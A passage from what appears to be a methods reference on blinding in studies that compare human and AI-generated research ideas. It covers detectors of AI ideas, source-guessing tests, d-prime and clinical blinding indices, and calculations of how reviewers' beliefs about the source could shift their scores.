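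The largest drop came when the model received the content of each point. The result changed much less when it received the themes and even the order of the parts. Similarly, in *IdeaTaste*, agents often addressed the same problem as human papers but seldom proposed the same plan. In both cases, specific details separated humans from AI better than the general subject did.

It is less certain whether this carries over to research proposals. IdeaLens was trained on web documents such as news articles, blogs and product reviews, with only about 8.5% academic writing. Its labels came from a detector of AI wording, on the assumption that whoever wrote a text also came up with its ideas. In four collections of AI-written peer reviews, which are closer to research than most web documents, it detected between 65% and 92% of the reviews.

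Rajendhran and colleagues also ran IdeaLens on proposals from the Stanford study. It flagged 95.9% of 97 AI proposals and labeled 89.6% of 48 human ones as human. (The study had only 81 distinct AI proposals, so the 97 probably include some of them twice.) With so few human proposals, a 95% confidence interval for the second figure would run from about 78% to 95%. The detector's threshold was meant to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, but here it flagged about 10%. With a separate threshold for each type of document, set to the same 1% target, it flagged all the AI proposals but labeled only 81.2% of the human ones as human.

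Wording may have contributed to these figures, so they may be weaker evidence of content cues than they look. Pangram 4 separated the same proposals just as well, flagging every AI proposal and labeling 87.5% of the human ones as human. Rajendhran and colleagues classify the human proposals as human ideas in AI prose, presumably because of the style normalization. If so, the light edit left enough human wording for a detector to find. IdeaLens reads outlines that copy some phrases from the original, so it may have picked up traces of that wording. A better test would paraphrase the outlines of these proposals before IdeaLens reads them.

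The cues may also change as models change. IdeaLens detected only 51% to 79% of stories from four newer models, compared with 97% for the older models in the same kind of test. A study that uses such a detector to measure leakage would need to check it on output from the system that produced the ideas.

### Why blinding cannot be perfect

If the ideas themselves differ by source, no normalizer can hide the source completely without damaging the ideas. The argument has four premises:

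1. Even on the same topic, humans and AI systems produce some kinds of ideas at different rates.
2. Reviewers have to see at least some of these differences in order to judge the ideas.
3. A faithful normalizer keeps whatever reviewers need to judge an idea.
4. Anyone who can see a feature, and knows that it is more common with one source, can guess the source better than chance.

It follows that a faithful normalizer always leaves some cue that a well-informed rater could use. The total variation distance expresses the same point. Let $T_I$ be the distance between the human and AI ideas and $T_W$ the distance between their write-ups after normalization. If the normalizer doesn't know the source and treats every text alike, it cannot add to the distance:

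$$T_W \le T_I$$

$T_W$ and $T_I$ are equal if a reader can always recover the idea from the write-up. Perfect blinding requires $T_W = 0$. When $T_I$ is greater than zero, the normalizer can achieve this only by making different ideas look the same.

The first premise is empirical, and the studies above support it, although each has a flaw that could inflate the difference. The second premise is weaker than it looks, because some differences are irrelevant to the evaluation. For example, if a model always tested its methods on one dataset and people used several equally good ones, a normalizer could replace the dataset names with "a standard benchmark" and remove little that evaluators need. If the sources differed only in such ways, blinding could be perfect.

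If human and AI ideas really differ in quality, a reviewer's own judgment of quality can be a cue to the source. Suppose the AI ideas in the Stanford study really were more novel by the 0.80 points that reviewers reported. With a standard deviation of about 1.8 and roughly bell-shaped scores, a rater who knew this could guess "AI" for every idea with an above-average novelty score and be right about 59% of the time.

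The fourth premise is about what an informed rater could do, not what reviewers actually do. In the small Stanford test, judges did no better than chance at telling the sources apart. The argument is compatible with that result because the judges may not have known which features to look for.

Suppose a reviewer receives one human and one AI proposal, written in the same style and addressing the same problem, and only one of them combines two existing methods. At the synthesis rates reported by Chen and colleagues, the reviewer would be right in 84% to 92% of such pairs by guessing that this one is the AI's, depending on the model. Editing couldn't remove this cue without replacing the idea. But in 60% to 75% of all pairs the cue would be absent, because both proposals or neither would combine existing methods.

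A researcher who adopts an AI's plan and submits it as her own creates a different problem. The study records her proposal as human, although by the definition used here its source is the AI. A rater who guesses "AI" from the method would be right about the idea and wrong according to the records. If a share *q* of the human writers did this without changing the plans, the distance between the two sets of ideas would shrink to

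$$(1-q)\,T_I$$

If every human participant used AI to produce their ideas, blinding would be perfect, but the study would be comparing AI ideas with AI ideas. When raters do poorly at guessing the source, the cause can therefore be AI use in the human group as well as successful style normalization.

People rarely leave a plan unchanged. Rajendhran and colleagues report that the people who wrote the 50 stories from AI outlines kept 94.1% of the outline on average, but that about a fifth of the points in the finished stories were new. IdeaLens flagged 68% of these stories from their outlines but only 6% from their full text. The added details apparently made the AI's plan much harder to recognize, though a research proposal leaves less room for invention than a story.

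### Cues that bear on quality

Some content cues are also faults or strengths, and a normalizer should not change them. One test is whether a reviewer would change the score for the same feature in a trusted colleague's proposal. A missing sample size would lower the score of any proposal, but a tendency to add a retrieval step would lower it only if the step was unnecessary.

Many of the features that IdeaLens associates with AI look like faults on this test. Rajendhran and colleagues found that AI texts tend to use details that would fit any similar subject, name methods without saying how to carry them out, claim more than the evidence supports, and omit costs and limitations. For example, the advice to software teams in one AI text is to prevent problems with "risk reduction strategies" and "Agile methodologies", without further detail. Reviewers would be right to give a research proposal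 this vague a lower feasibility score, whoever had written it. These findings come from web documents, but the Stanford reviewers made similar complaints about vague implementation.

Connecting separate lines of work is harder to classify, because a combination can be shallow or solve a real problem. Chen and colleagues had their annotating model rate how precisely each idea identified a mechanism or limiting factor, on a scale from 0 to 3. Human ideas averaged 2.56. Ideas from Qwen3-8B, a small model, averaged 1.76, and it produced superficial combinations in 20.6% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60 and almost never combined things superficially, but the distribution of its reasons for doing research was still very different from the human one, at a distance of 0.351. The cue came with lower quality in the small model, but in the stronger one it was, by these automated ratings, mostly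 a difference in preference.

The blind reviews in *IdeaTaste* suggest that an AI proposal's distance from human work can matter for its quality. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers on scales from 0 to 100. AI proposals that shared an idea with a human paper scored 15 points below the papers in expected success, and those without a human counterpart scored 26 points below. The gap in overall rating was about 11 points for both groups, so the reviewers seem to have been more doubtful that the unusual proposals would work, but not to have rated them lower overall than the other AI proposals.

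A difference in method can also affect scores through the reviewers' own preferences. Bao and colleagues had 6,749 scientists rate AI hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers. The scientists rated hypotheses closer to their own as more feasible, more likely to be true, and less novel. The Stanford scores show a similar pattern, with AI ideas rated higher on novelty and slightly lower on feasibility. If the AI ideas were further from what the reviewers would have proposed, this could explain some of the difference in scores even if no reviewer thought about the source. Topic matching controls for reviewers' preferences about topics but not about methods.

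## Asking raters to guess the source

Asking reviewers to guess each idea's source is the direct way to find out whether they notice the remaining cues. A guess takes a few seconds, but the result depends a good deal on who guesses, when they guess and which answers the form allows.

### Who guesses, and when

The guesses of the reviewers who score the ideas are the most relevant, because their suspicions could affect the comparison. But a reviewer who has to guess the source will start thinking about it. Separate judges avoid this problem. They can also look at the original write-ups, which shows how much the normalizer hid. Si and colleagues used separate judges for their small test.

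The other two studies discussed here asked the reviewers themselves to guess the source. The physics reviewers in the study by Liu and colleagues guessed first, which committed them to a belief before they gave any scores. *IdeaTaste* put the guess last on the form, but this protects the scores less than it seems to, because each reviewer filled in the same form for at least 32 documents and knew from the second one on that the question was coming.

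Asking for the guess after scoring has a different weakness, because the scores can influence the guess. A reviewer who has just given a plan low marks may conclude that a machine wrote it. Clinical trials have a similar problem, because patients who recover tend to conclude that they got the real drug. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends asking patients before they can feel the effects of the treatment. A review of ideas has no such moment, because a reviewer who has read enough to guess has also begun to form an opinion.

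The *IdeaTaste* results give some reason to think that low scores didn't drive reviewers' guesses about the source. Proposals by Llama 4 Scout got by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100, and reviewers labeled 81% of them as AI. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 46.9, close to the human papers, and reviewers labeled 88% of its proposals as AI. With 32 reviews per model, the difference is only two guesses, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if reviewers simply labeled bad work as AI.

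Liu and colleagues tested the order of the two tasks, though only with a language model as the reviewer. The order made no significant difference to the model's ratings or guesses, but human reviewers may well behave differently. It is probably safest to collect all the scores for a batch first, then have the reviewers reread the same texts and guess the source, without telling them in advance about the guessing.

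### Forced choice or "don't know"

Liu and colleagues made their reviewers choose between "human" and "AI", while *IdeaTaste* also offered "unclear". The extra option seems more honest, but clinical researchers disagree about what such an answer means. James and colleagues, who proposed the older of the two standard blinding indices, treated "don't know" as the best sign of successful blinding. Bang and colleagues, who proposed the newer one, were more suspicious. According to *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes*, they thought people may say "don't know" to appear balanced, even if they lean one way.

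How often people answer "don't know" also depends on how they are asked. Petroff and colleagues compare two hospitals in the same heart trial, where 8 of 28 patients gave that answer at one and 52 of 72 at the other. They see no reason to think the blinding was so much better at the second hospital, and recommend removing the option so that people with no idea can pick at random. They acknowledge that some people will leave the question blank instead.

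A follow-up question avoids most of this problem. In a 1994 trial of a cholesterol drug, the researchers asked participants who had answered "don't know" to guess anyway. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) reports that 79 of the 165 on the drug (48%) and 36 of the 81 on the placebo (44%) guessed that they were taking the drug. The similar shares suggest that the undecided participants did know very little. A study of research ideas could ask the same follow-up question of raters who answer "unclear", with little extra work.

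### What raters know about the mix

If raters know that three quarters of the texts come from an AI, they can label everything "AI" and be right 75% of the time. The physics study had this mix, with 24 AI plans and 8 human ones, but no reviewer knew the ratio. *IdeaTaste* used equal numbers of each so that nobody could do well by favoring one label.

Raters who don't know what share of the texts is by AI tend to assume one. One of the physics reviewers guessed "AI" for a plan because they had "already selected two humans". To keep raters from basing a guess on their earlier guesses, the instructions could say that the share of AI texts varies from reviewer to reviewer, provided that it does.

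It also matters whether raters know that some texts may be AI-written. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a systematic review of human detection of AI, describes an experiment in which women chatted with either a person or a chatbot. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know. There were only 21 participants, so the exact figures mean little. Still, asking raters to guess the source gives them the same warning, so guess tests may overstate how much an unsuspecting reviewer would notice.

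At the other extreme, a study can disclose the source. The reviewers in *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation* (2026) knew that AI had generated every idea they ranked, and the blinding hid only which system had produced each one. This works for comparing AI systems, but if some of the ideas were human, it would be false to tell reviewers that AI had generated them all.

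### Accuracy by source and discriminability

A single accuracy figure is easy to misread because it depends on the proportion of human and AI plans. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the smaller models that Liu and colleagues tested, recognized all 8 human plans and 16 of the 24 AI plans, for an overall accuracy of 75%. Labeling every plan "AI" would have given the same accuracy while misidentifying all 8 human plans.

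It is therefore necessary to measure both the hit rate *H*, which is the share of AI texts that raters call AI, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of human texts that they call AI. Either rate is hard to interpret without the other. For example, Ramos lists a study in which language instructors had a 28% chance of identifying a machine translation. If they also called 28% of the human translations machine-made, they couldn't tell the two apart. If they called 80% of the human translations machine-made, they could tell the two apart quite well but had the labels backwards.

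Discriminability, written *d′* ("d-prime"), combines the two rates. It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that every text gives the rater an impression of how AI-like it is. The impressions of the human texts and those of the AI texts each form a bell curve, with the same spread, and the rater says "AI" whenever the impression exceeds some threshold. *d′* is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations:

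$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. *d′* is 0 when raters call human and AI texts "AI" equally often, whether that is 10% or 90% of the time.

The advantage of *d′* is that it separates what raters can perceive from how readily they say "AI". A suspicious rater has a low threshold, which raises both rates together and leaves *d′* unchanged. It also translates into something more concrete. If a rater sees one human and one AI text and has to pick the AI one, the expected accuracy is

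$$\Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given point. A *d′* of 1 gives 76%, and a *d′* of 2 gives 92%.

An "unclear" answer fits this scheme if it lies between "human" and "AI" on a single scale. *H* and *F* then count only the definite "AI" answers, and *d′* should be about the same however sure the rater must be before answering "AI".

### The indices of James and Bang

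Clinical trials mostly use two blinding indices that James and Bang developed with their colleagues. Bang's index is the simpler one. It has a separate value for each source, and with *c* correct guesses, *w* wrong ones and *u* "don't know" answers about the texts from that source, it is

$$\text{Bang} = \frac{c - w}{c + w + u}$$

The index is 1 if every guess is correct, 0 if equal numbers of guesses are right and wrong, and −1 if every guess is wrong. "Don't know" answers move it closer to 0.

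James's index has one value for the whole study. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give it as

$$J = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + P_D + (1 - P_D)\,\frac{P_O - P_E}{P_E}\right]$$

*P<sub>D</sub>* is the share of "don't know" answers. *P<sub>O</sub>* is the observed share of wrong guesses among the definite ones, with a weight of 0.5, and *P<sub>E</sub>* is the share, with the same weight, that would be wrong if the guesses had nothing to do with the source. The weight cancels out. With *e* for the observed share of wrong guesses and *e*<sub>0</sub> for the expected one, the formula becomes

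$$J = P_D + (1 - P_D)\,\frac{e}{2e_0}$$

The index is 0 if everyone guesses correctly, 0.5 if everyone guesses at random, and 1 if everyone says "don't know". It also reaches 1 if everyone guesses wrong and there are equally many texts from both sources, even though raters who are always wrong have obviously noticed a difference between the sources. This is one of Petroff and colleagues' main complaints about the index.

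As a rough cut-off, researchers treat blinding as successful when the James index is above 0.5 or the Bang indices are within 0.2 of zero (some allow 0.3). Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call these cut-offs ad hoc and put more trust in the estimates and their confidence intervals.

In one of their examples, a 2023 trial, cardiologists received first readings of scans from either an AI program or a human sonographer and then guessed which. For the 1,740 AI readings, they were right 557 times, wrong 427 times and undecided 756 times. For the 1,755 human readings, the counts were 573, 418 and 764. The Bang index is therefore (557 − 427)/1,740, or 0.07, for the AI readings and 0.09 for the human ones. The James index is 0.68, mainly because 43% of the answers were "don't know". The blinding worked by any of the cut-offs, although with almost 3,500 answers both Bang indices are still clearly above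 zero.

The two Bang values have to be read together, because either one alone can look like a failure of blinding. Petroff and colleagues cite an acupuncture trial in which 33 of 44 patients given real acupuncture thought they had the real treatment, as did 36 of 45 given a sham version. The indices were 0.50 and −0.60, but the patients could not tell the treatments apart. Most in both groups were optimistic and assumed they had the real one. Reviewers who guess "AI" for most ideas would produce the same pattern, with a positive index for AI ideas and a negative one for human ideas.

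To avoid such confusion, Petroff and colleagues propose using only the difference between the two groups in how often people guess the treatment. For research ideas, this difference is *H* − *F*. It has the same zero point as *d′* and is easier to explain, but it varies somewhat with the raters' threshold.

### The Stanford test

The judges in the Stanford test were right 50% of the time after style normalization. If they saw equal numbers of human and AI ideas, their *d′* was 0.

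The main text doesn't report how many judges took part or how many judgments they made, and calls the study only "small-scale". It also doesn't give separate accuracies for human and AI ideas. The number of judgments matters because a small sample leaves the judges' true accuracy uncertain. If they made 20 judgments and got 10 right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 27% to 73%. At the upper end, the judges would recognize the source almost three times out of four, and the test would have a fair chance of failing to detect this.

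The main text also gives no accuracy for the original write-ups, so the result can't show that the normalizer made the source harder to guess. The judges might have scored 50% on the originals too, given how badly people do in most detection studies. Testing a second group of judges on the original texts would have settled the question.

If the judges had been right 75% of the time in the long run, they would have gotten 10 or fewer correct in only about 1.4% of tests with 20 judgments. So a score that low, even on such a small test, would make very strong leakage unlikely, at least to judges like these.

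### Four reviewers of physics plans

The plans that Liu and colleagues compared are a special case because every project idea came from a human expert. For each of eight projects, the expert supplied a title, a background and a goal, and a human researcher and three language models each wrote a one-page plan. The reviewers were therefore guessing only who had written the plan.

The normalization was light. All the plans had the same four headings and visual format. ChatGPT corrected typos and grammar in the human plans, but not the AI plans, with instructions to change the content as little as possible.

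The four reviewers labeled all 32 plans, which makes 128 guesses. The reported rates of 79% for AI plans and 72% for human ones correspond to 76 correct out of 96 and 23 out of 32. Overall they were right 77% of the time, barely more than the 75% available to someone who always said "AI". The *d′* tells a different story. With *H* at 0.79 and *F* at 0.28,

$$d' = 0.81 - (-0.58) = 1.39$$

so with one plan of each kind in front of them, they should pick out the AI plan about 84% of the time.

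Accuracy ranged from 59% for the worst reviewer to 88% for the best, which fits 19 and 28 correct out of 32. The other two must then have averaged about 26. One reason for the spread is that reviewers took some of the same features as signs of opposite sources, human for one reviewer and AI for another. Some of the reviewers' rules were also wrong. They treated a mention of LiteBIRD, a planned space telescope, as a sign that the writer was an insider from a particular institute. Liu and colleagues print the four plans for one project in full, and the only one that mentions LiteBIRD is by ChatGPT.

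Those four plans also differ in duration, which is a much better cue. The human plan describes an internship and takes 12 to 16 weeks, while the AI plans for the same project take 12, 15 and 20 months. No change of style would hide this difference. It probably comes more from the assignment than from how people and models think, since the human planner seems to have had a particular internship in mind and the models' prompt did not specify the time available.

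### Eleven reviewers in IdeaTaste

The *IdeaTaste* reviewers wrote two reviews of each text, for a total of 192 reviews of AI proposals and 192 of human papers. They labeled the text as AI in 166 (86%) of the reviews of AI proposals and 75 (39%) of the reviews of human papers.

These reviewers caught more of the AI texts than the physicists did, but also wrongly accused more of the human ones. The result is almost the same discriminability:

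$$d' = 1.10 - (-0.28) = 1.38$$

The headline rates differ because the two groups of reviewers had different thresholds for guessing AI. At their *d′*, physics reviewers suspicious enough to catch 86% of the AI plans would also have mislabeled about 39% of the human ones, as the *IdeaTaste* reviewers did. The close agreement is partly luck, since both estimates of *d′* are imprecise. If we treat all guesses as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.8 to 1.9 in the physics study and 1.1 to 1.7 in *IdeaTaste*.

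The Bang index can't be calculated exactly, because *IdeaTaste* doesn't report how many of the answers other than "AI" were "unclear". The 192 reviews of AI proposals included 26 answers other than "AI". If all 26 were "unclear", the index is 166/192, or 0.86. If all 26 were "real paper", it is (166 − 26)/192, or 0.73. The 192 reviews of human papers included 117 answers other than "AI". If all 117 were "real paper", the index is (117 − 75)/192, or 0.22, and each "unclear" answer lowers it. At least a few answers must have been "unclear", since the printed examples include an unsure reviewer for one text of each kind.

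The table shows these results alongside those from the trial with the cardiologists. The counts for the two studies of research plans and ideas were reconstructed from the published percentages. In calculating *d′*, "unclear" and "don't know" count as answers other than "AI".

| Measure | Liu and colleagues | *IdeaTaste* | Cardiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI texts called AI | 76 of 96 (79%) | 166 of 192 (86%) | 557 of 1,740 (32%) |
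| Human texts called AI | 9 of 32 (28%) | 75 of 192 (39%) | 418 of 1,755 (24%) |
| *d′* | 1.39 | 1.38 | 0.24 |
| Bang index, AI texts | 0.58 | 0.73 to 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Bang index, human texts | 0.44 | −0.39 to 0.22 | 0.09 |
| James index | 0.27 | 0.26 to 0.71 | 0.68 |

The James index for *IdeaTaste* could be above or below the 0.5 cut-off, depending on the missing number. Future studies should publish all three counts for each source.

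*IdeaTaste* doesn't test full style normalization, because its reviewers also saw the original titles and abstracts. A reviewer could guess the source very accurately by checking these for experimental results, without any sense of what AI ideas are like.

The write-up seems to have influenced reviewers' guesses more than the idea did. Half of the AI proposals shared at least a research problem with a human paper, and the other half had no human counterpart. If reviewers had recognized AI by its unusual ideas, they should have caught more of the second group, but they labeled 86% of each group as AI. The grouping is crude, since some of the matched proposals agreed with a paper only on the problem, so differences in method could still have revealed their source.

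The AI-assisted papers among the human ones also affect the 39% false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who called one of them "AI" may have correctly recognized AI wording in a paper whose idea was human. If, for illustration, a fifth of the human papers read just like the AI proposals, the false-alarm rate for the rest would be about 27%, and *d′* would be 1.7 instead of 1.4.

### How people do with other kinds of text

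Both results are unusually high. Ramos reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognize AI text, images or voices, and 17 of the studies cast doubt on people's ability to do better than chance. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above 50%. The average accuracy, weighted by number of participants, was 58% for texts that usually serve as evidence of someone's competence, such as personal statements, essays and manuscripts.

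Some of these studies used tasks fairly close to reviewing research. Twenty experienced surgeons correctly identified the source of full-length manuscripts 54% of the time. In a German study, 63 university lecturers read excerpts from texts in the style of student theses and correctly identified 57% of the AI excerpts and 64% of the human ones. This corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.5, well below the values in the two studies above.

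However, the count of two out of 24 understates how well people can identify the source. Ramos calculated the confidence intervals from the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each one judged. The result for two expert poets who both recognized an AI poem therefore counts as compatible with guessing, which is reasonable for two judgments. But the same rule applies to two raters of application statements who were right 97% and 99% of the time. The review shows that most people are poor at identifying the source most of the time, but it doesn't rule out that a few are very good at it.

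Reviewers of research plans and ideas may have done better for several reasons. They worked in or near the field, so they could notice an odd timeline or a method that made no sense. They also saw at least 32 texts each, enough to learn the patterns in the models' texts. The design of each comparison also introduced a giveaway, the internship in one and the experimental results in the other. Without such giveaways, the same reviewers might well have a lower *d′*.

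### How many guesses a study needs

The table shows what researchers can conclude if exactly half of the guesses are right. The last column gives the largest *d′* within the 95% confidence interval, assuming equal numbers of human and AI texts and raters who don't favor either answer.

| Guesses | Possible true accuracy | Largest possible *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27% to 73% | 1.21 |
| 40 | 34% to 66% | 0.84 |
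| 100 | 40% to 60% | 0.52 |
| 200 | 43% to 57% | 0.36 |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | 0.25 |

A study needs about 47 guesses to have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 70%. It needs about 194 guesses for 60%, and about 783 for 55%. Most studies with expert reviewers can't collect 783 guesses, so weak leakage will usually go unnoticed.

Reviewers can easily provide a few hundred guesses. The Stanford study had 228 reviews of human ideas and the agent's top-ranked ideas. Adding one question to the end of each review would have narrowed the interval around 50% to between 43% and 57%, without recruiting anyone else.

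These calculations assume that every guess is independent, which is rarely true. The physics study had 32 guesses about only eight human plans. If the guesses are independent, the interval around 72% runs from about 55% to 84%. If the four reviewers had always agreed, there would effectively be only eight observations, and the interval would run from about 38% to 91%. They disagreed a lot, so the first interval is probably closer to the truth. Still, for a given number of guesses, it is better to have many texts with one or two guesses each than a few texts that everyone judges.

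### What a trained classifier adds

When raters guess the source at chance level, either the cues are gone or the raters missed them. A classifier trained on labeled examples can help decide between the two, because it doesn't depend on hunches about what AI writing looks like. If it guesses the source of new texts better than chance, the cues are still there, and a rater who learned to recognize them might use them too.

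The two kinds of test gave very different results on the Stanford proposals. The judges were right half of the time, but the idea detector IdeaLens later separated the proposals by source with rates that correspond to a *d′* of about 3. Some of the cues it used may be invisible to human readers, so its success doesn't show that the Stanford reviewers knew the source. But their blinding did depend partly on their missing cues in the text, and reviewers who have since read much more AI text may notice more of them.

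In the physics study, two language models without special training, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, each identified the source of all 32 plans correctly. They gave much the same reasons as the human reviewers but applied them consistently. Only eight of the plans were written by humans, so a perfect score is still compatible with a true accuracy as low as 63% on human texts. Even so, the models' results make it hard to blame the human reviewers' mistakes on a lack of cues.

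A classifier's failure to identify the source is better evidence of good blinding than a person's failure, though a stronger classifier might still succeed. No classifier can measure what the reviewers believed about the source while they were scoring, so researchers have to ask them.

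## What correct guesses do and do not show about bias

A high rate of correct guesses doesn't show why reviewers guessed correctly or whether their beliefs about the source changed their scores. A reviewer who correctly labels a proposal "AI" may have noticed a cue to its source, or she may have thought the proposal was poor and expected poor work from a machine. Even if she recognized the source, she may have scored the proposal fairly.

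### The same problem in clinical trials

Suppose a drug works and nobody in the trial can tell the pills apart. Of the patients on the drug, 70% recover, compared with 40% of those on the placebo. Everyone who recovered guesses "drug" and everyone else guesses "placebo". The guesses are then right for 70% of the drug group and 60% of the placebo group, which gives Bang indices of 0.40 and 0.20. By the usual cut-off of 0.2, the blinding failed in the drug group, even though patients based their guesses only on whether they had recovered. A more effective drug would raise that group's index further, even if the pills were still indistinguishable.

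Trial researchers disagree about whether such tests are useful. Opponents argue that a patient's guess at the end of a trial mostly reflects their hunch about whether the treatment worked. Supporters reply that side effects or a bitter taste can reveal the treatment, and that without a test readers have to take the blinding on trust. Petroff and colleagues advise asking for guesses early, which avoids part of the problem.

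CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomized trials, once included an item on how researchers had evaluated the success of blinding. The 2010 version dropped it because the practice had little empirical evidence behind it and there were theoretical doubts about whether any such test was valid. That version kept the item on how researchers did the blinding and added one on how similar the treatments were. For research ideas, the counterpart would be to report the normalizer's prompt and some pairs of rewritten proposals, so that readers can judge the similarity.

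The problem is in one respect worse for comparisons of ideas than for drug trials. A laboratory can measure a patient's cholesterol whatever the patient believes, but a reviewer's score is itself an opinion, and that opinion and the reviewer's guess about the source can influence each other. But researchers can show the same proposal to several people under different conditions, which gives them options that a drug trial lacks.

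### Did low quality drive the guesses?

Reviewers in *IdeaTaste* labeled 86% of AI proposals and 39% of human papers as AI. The table breaks this down by the model that wrote the proposals. Ratings run from 0 to 100.

| Source | Overall rating | Reviews that said "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 22.5 | 26 of 32 (81%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 35.6 | 29 of 32 (91%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.4 | 27 of 32 (84%) |
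| K2 Horizon | 42.5 | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.4 | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.9 | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Human papers | 49.5 | 75 of 192 (39%) |

The two-label difference between Llama and DeepSeek is only weak evidence against the idea that reviewers labeled proposals as AI because they were poor. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 24 points in DeepSeek's direction to 12 points in Llama's, so reviewers could still have been moderately more likely to label worse proposals as AI. The six counts also vary no more than we would expect by chance.

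DeepSeek's proposals make a better comparison with the human papers. Reviewers gave the two groups almost the same overall ratings and scored DeepSeek higher on soundness, presentation and contribution, yet they labeled 88% of its proposals as AI, against 39% of the papers. The interval for that difference runs from about 35 to 62 points, and it should be somewhat wider because the 32 reviews cover only 16 proposals. Overall quality can't explain the difference. The reviewers may have noticed surface cues or the lack of experimental results. They may also have reacted to specific weaknesses, since DeepSeek's proposals scored 8 points lower than the papers on feasibility and 9 points lower on expected success.

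The gap in overall ratings also seems too small to explain how well reviewers guessed the source. A *d′* of 1.38 means that the two sources lie 1.38 standard deviations apart on whatever the reviewers used to guess. If they used the overall rating, where the sources differ by 10.9 points, the standard deviation would have to be about 8 points. But the rating scale has six levels 20 points apart, and the human average falls about halfway between two of them. The ratings of the human papers must therefore have a standard deviation of at least 10 points, and 20 is more realistic. With 20, a reviewer who guessed from quality alone would pick the AI text out of a pair about 65% of the time, whereas a *d′* of 1.38 corresponds to about 84%.

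Quality could still have influenced some of the guesses. Among the printed examples, one reviewer gave a human paper the lowest rating of the group and called it AI, and another took a highly rated proposal by Claude Haiku 4.5 for a human paper. Researchers should compare guesses and scores review by review within each source. If the human papers labeled "AI" have much lower ratings than the other human papers, then either low quality prompted the label or the suspicion lowered the rating, but the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

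### How far a belief can shift the gap

Suppose that a reviewer who believes an AI produced a text takes *b* points off its score. *H* is the share of AI texts that reviewers believe to be AI, and *F* is the same share for human texts. If the average scores without any such beliefs would be $Q_A$ and $Q_H$, reviewers actually give averages of $Q_A - bH$ and $Q_H - bF$. The measured gap is therefore

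$$D = (Q_A - Q_H) - b(H - F)$$

The last term is *B*, the belief part of the gap introduced at the start of this reference, so $B = -b(H-F)$. If reviewers give AI ideas a bonus, *b* is negative.

Because *b* and *H* − *F* are multiplied, the gap stays correct if either is zero. Reviewers who recognize every AI text but don't care about the source leave the gap unchanged. So do reviewers who are strongly prejudiced against AI but can't tell which texts it produced, because they penalize both sources equally often. Their penalties still add noise and lower both averages.

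In *IdeaTaste*, the difference in guess rates is 0.865 − 0.391 = 0.474, and AI proposals trail human papers by 10.9 points in overall rating. For belief to explain the whole gap, the penalty would have to be

$$b = \frac{10.9}{0.474} \approx 23 \text{ points}$$

That penalty is more than a full level of the rating scale. A reviewer who would otherwise have rated a text "marginally above" the acceptance threshold would have to rate it slightly lower than "marginally below". A penalty of 10 points would explain 4.7 points of the gap, and one of 5 points would explain 2.4. On the other measures, belief could explain the whole 4-point gap in presentation with a penalty of about 9 points, but the 20-point gap in expected success would take a penalty of about 43.

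It doesn't matter for this calculation why reviewers believed that a text was AI. A belief that began with a weak argument in the text can lower the score just as much as one that began with a telltale name. The calculation does depend on several other assumptions:

- **The penalty is the same for both sources.** Suspicion might do less harm to a human paper, because its strengths reassure the reviewer. If only the AI texts lost points, a penalty of about 13 would be enough to explain the gap.
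- **The recorded guess matches the belief during scoring.** Reviewers who became suspicious only when they reached the last question had already given their scores. The true difference in beliefs would then be smaller, and the penalty would have to be larger.
- **"Unclear" means no penalty.** A reviewer who is half convinced may take off half the points.
- **Scores have room to fall.** Llama's proposals averaged 22.5, so many of them could not have lost another 23 points.
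- **The reviewers who recognize AI best are no harsher than the rest.** Suppose half the reviewers take off 40 points and have a difference in guess rates of 0.80, while the other half take off nothing and have a difference of 0.15. The averages are 20 points and about 0.47, which would suggest a shift of 9.5 points. The actual shift is 16.

Given these uncertainties, 23 points is a rough guide. It makes it unlikely that prejudice explains the whole gap in overall rating, but prejudice could still explain a good part of it.

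In the physics study by Liu and colleagues, reviewers guessed each idea's source before scoring it, and they guessed "AI" 51 percentage points more often for AI ideas than for human ones. The two groups' average scores were nearly equal. If reviewers took half a point off the five-point score of every idea they guessed was AI, the AI ideas would have led by about a quarter of a point without that penalty.

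Bias could explain the Stanford result only if it favored AI, because the AI ideas scored higher on novelty there. Suppose reviewers guessed "AI" 20 percentage points more often for AI ideas than for human ones. Believing that an idea came from AI would then have to raise its novelty score by 4 points out of 10 to account for all of the 0.80-point lead. With the larger difference found in *IdeaTaste*, it would still have to raise the score by 1.7 points. If reviewers were prejudiced against AI, the reported lead would be too small.

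### Experiments on the size of the penalty

The cleanest way to estimate *b* is the random labeling described earlier, with false labels as well as true ones.

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to this with research texts. Its 69 participants all had some background in statistics or computing, and most had doctorates. They read abstracts of machine learning papers. Each paper had its original abstract, one edited by Llama 3.1 8B and one written entirely by that model. In a random half of the design, participants were told how each abstract was produced, and in the other half they were asked to guess.

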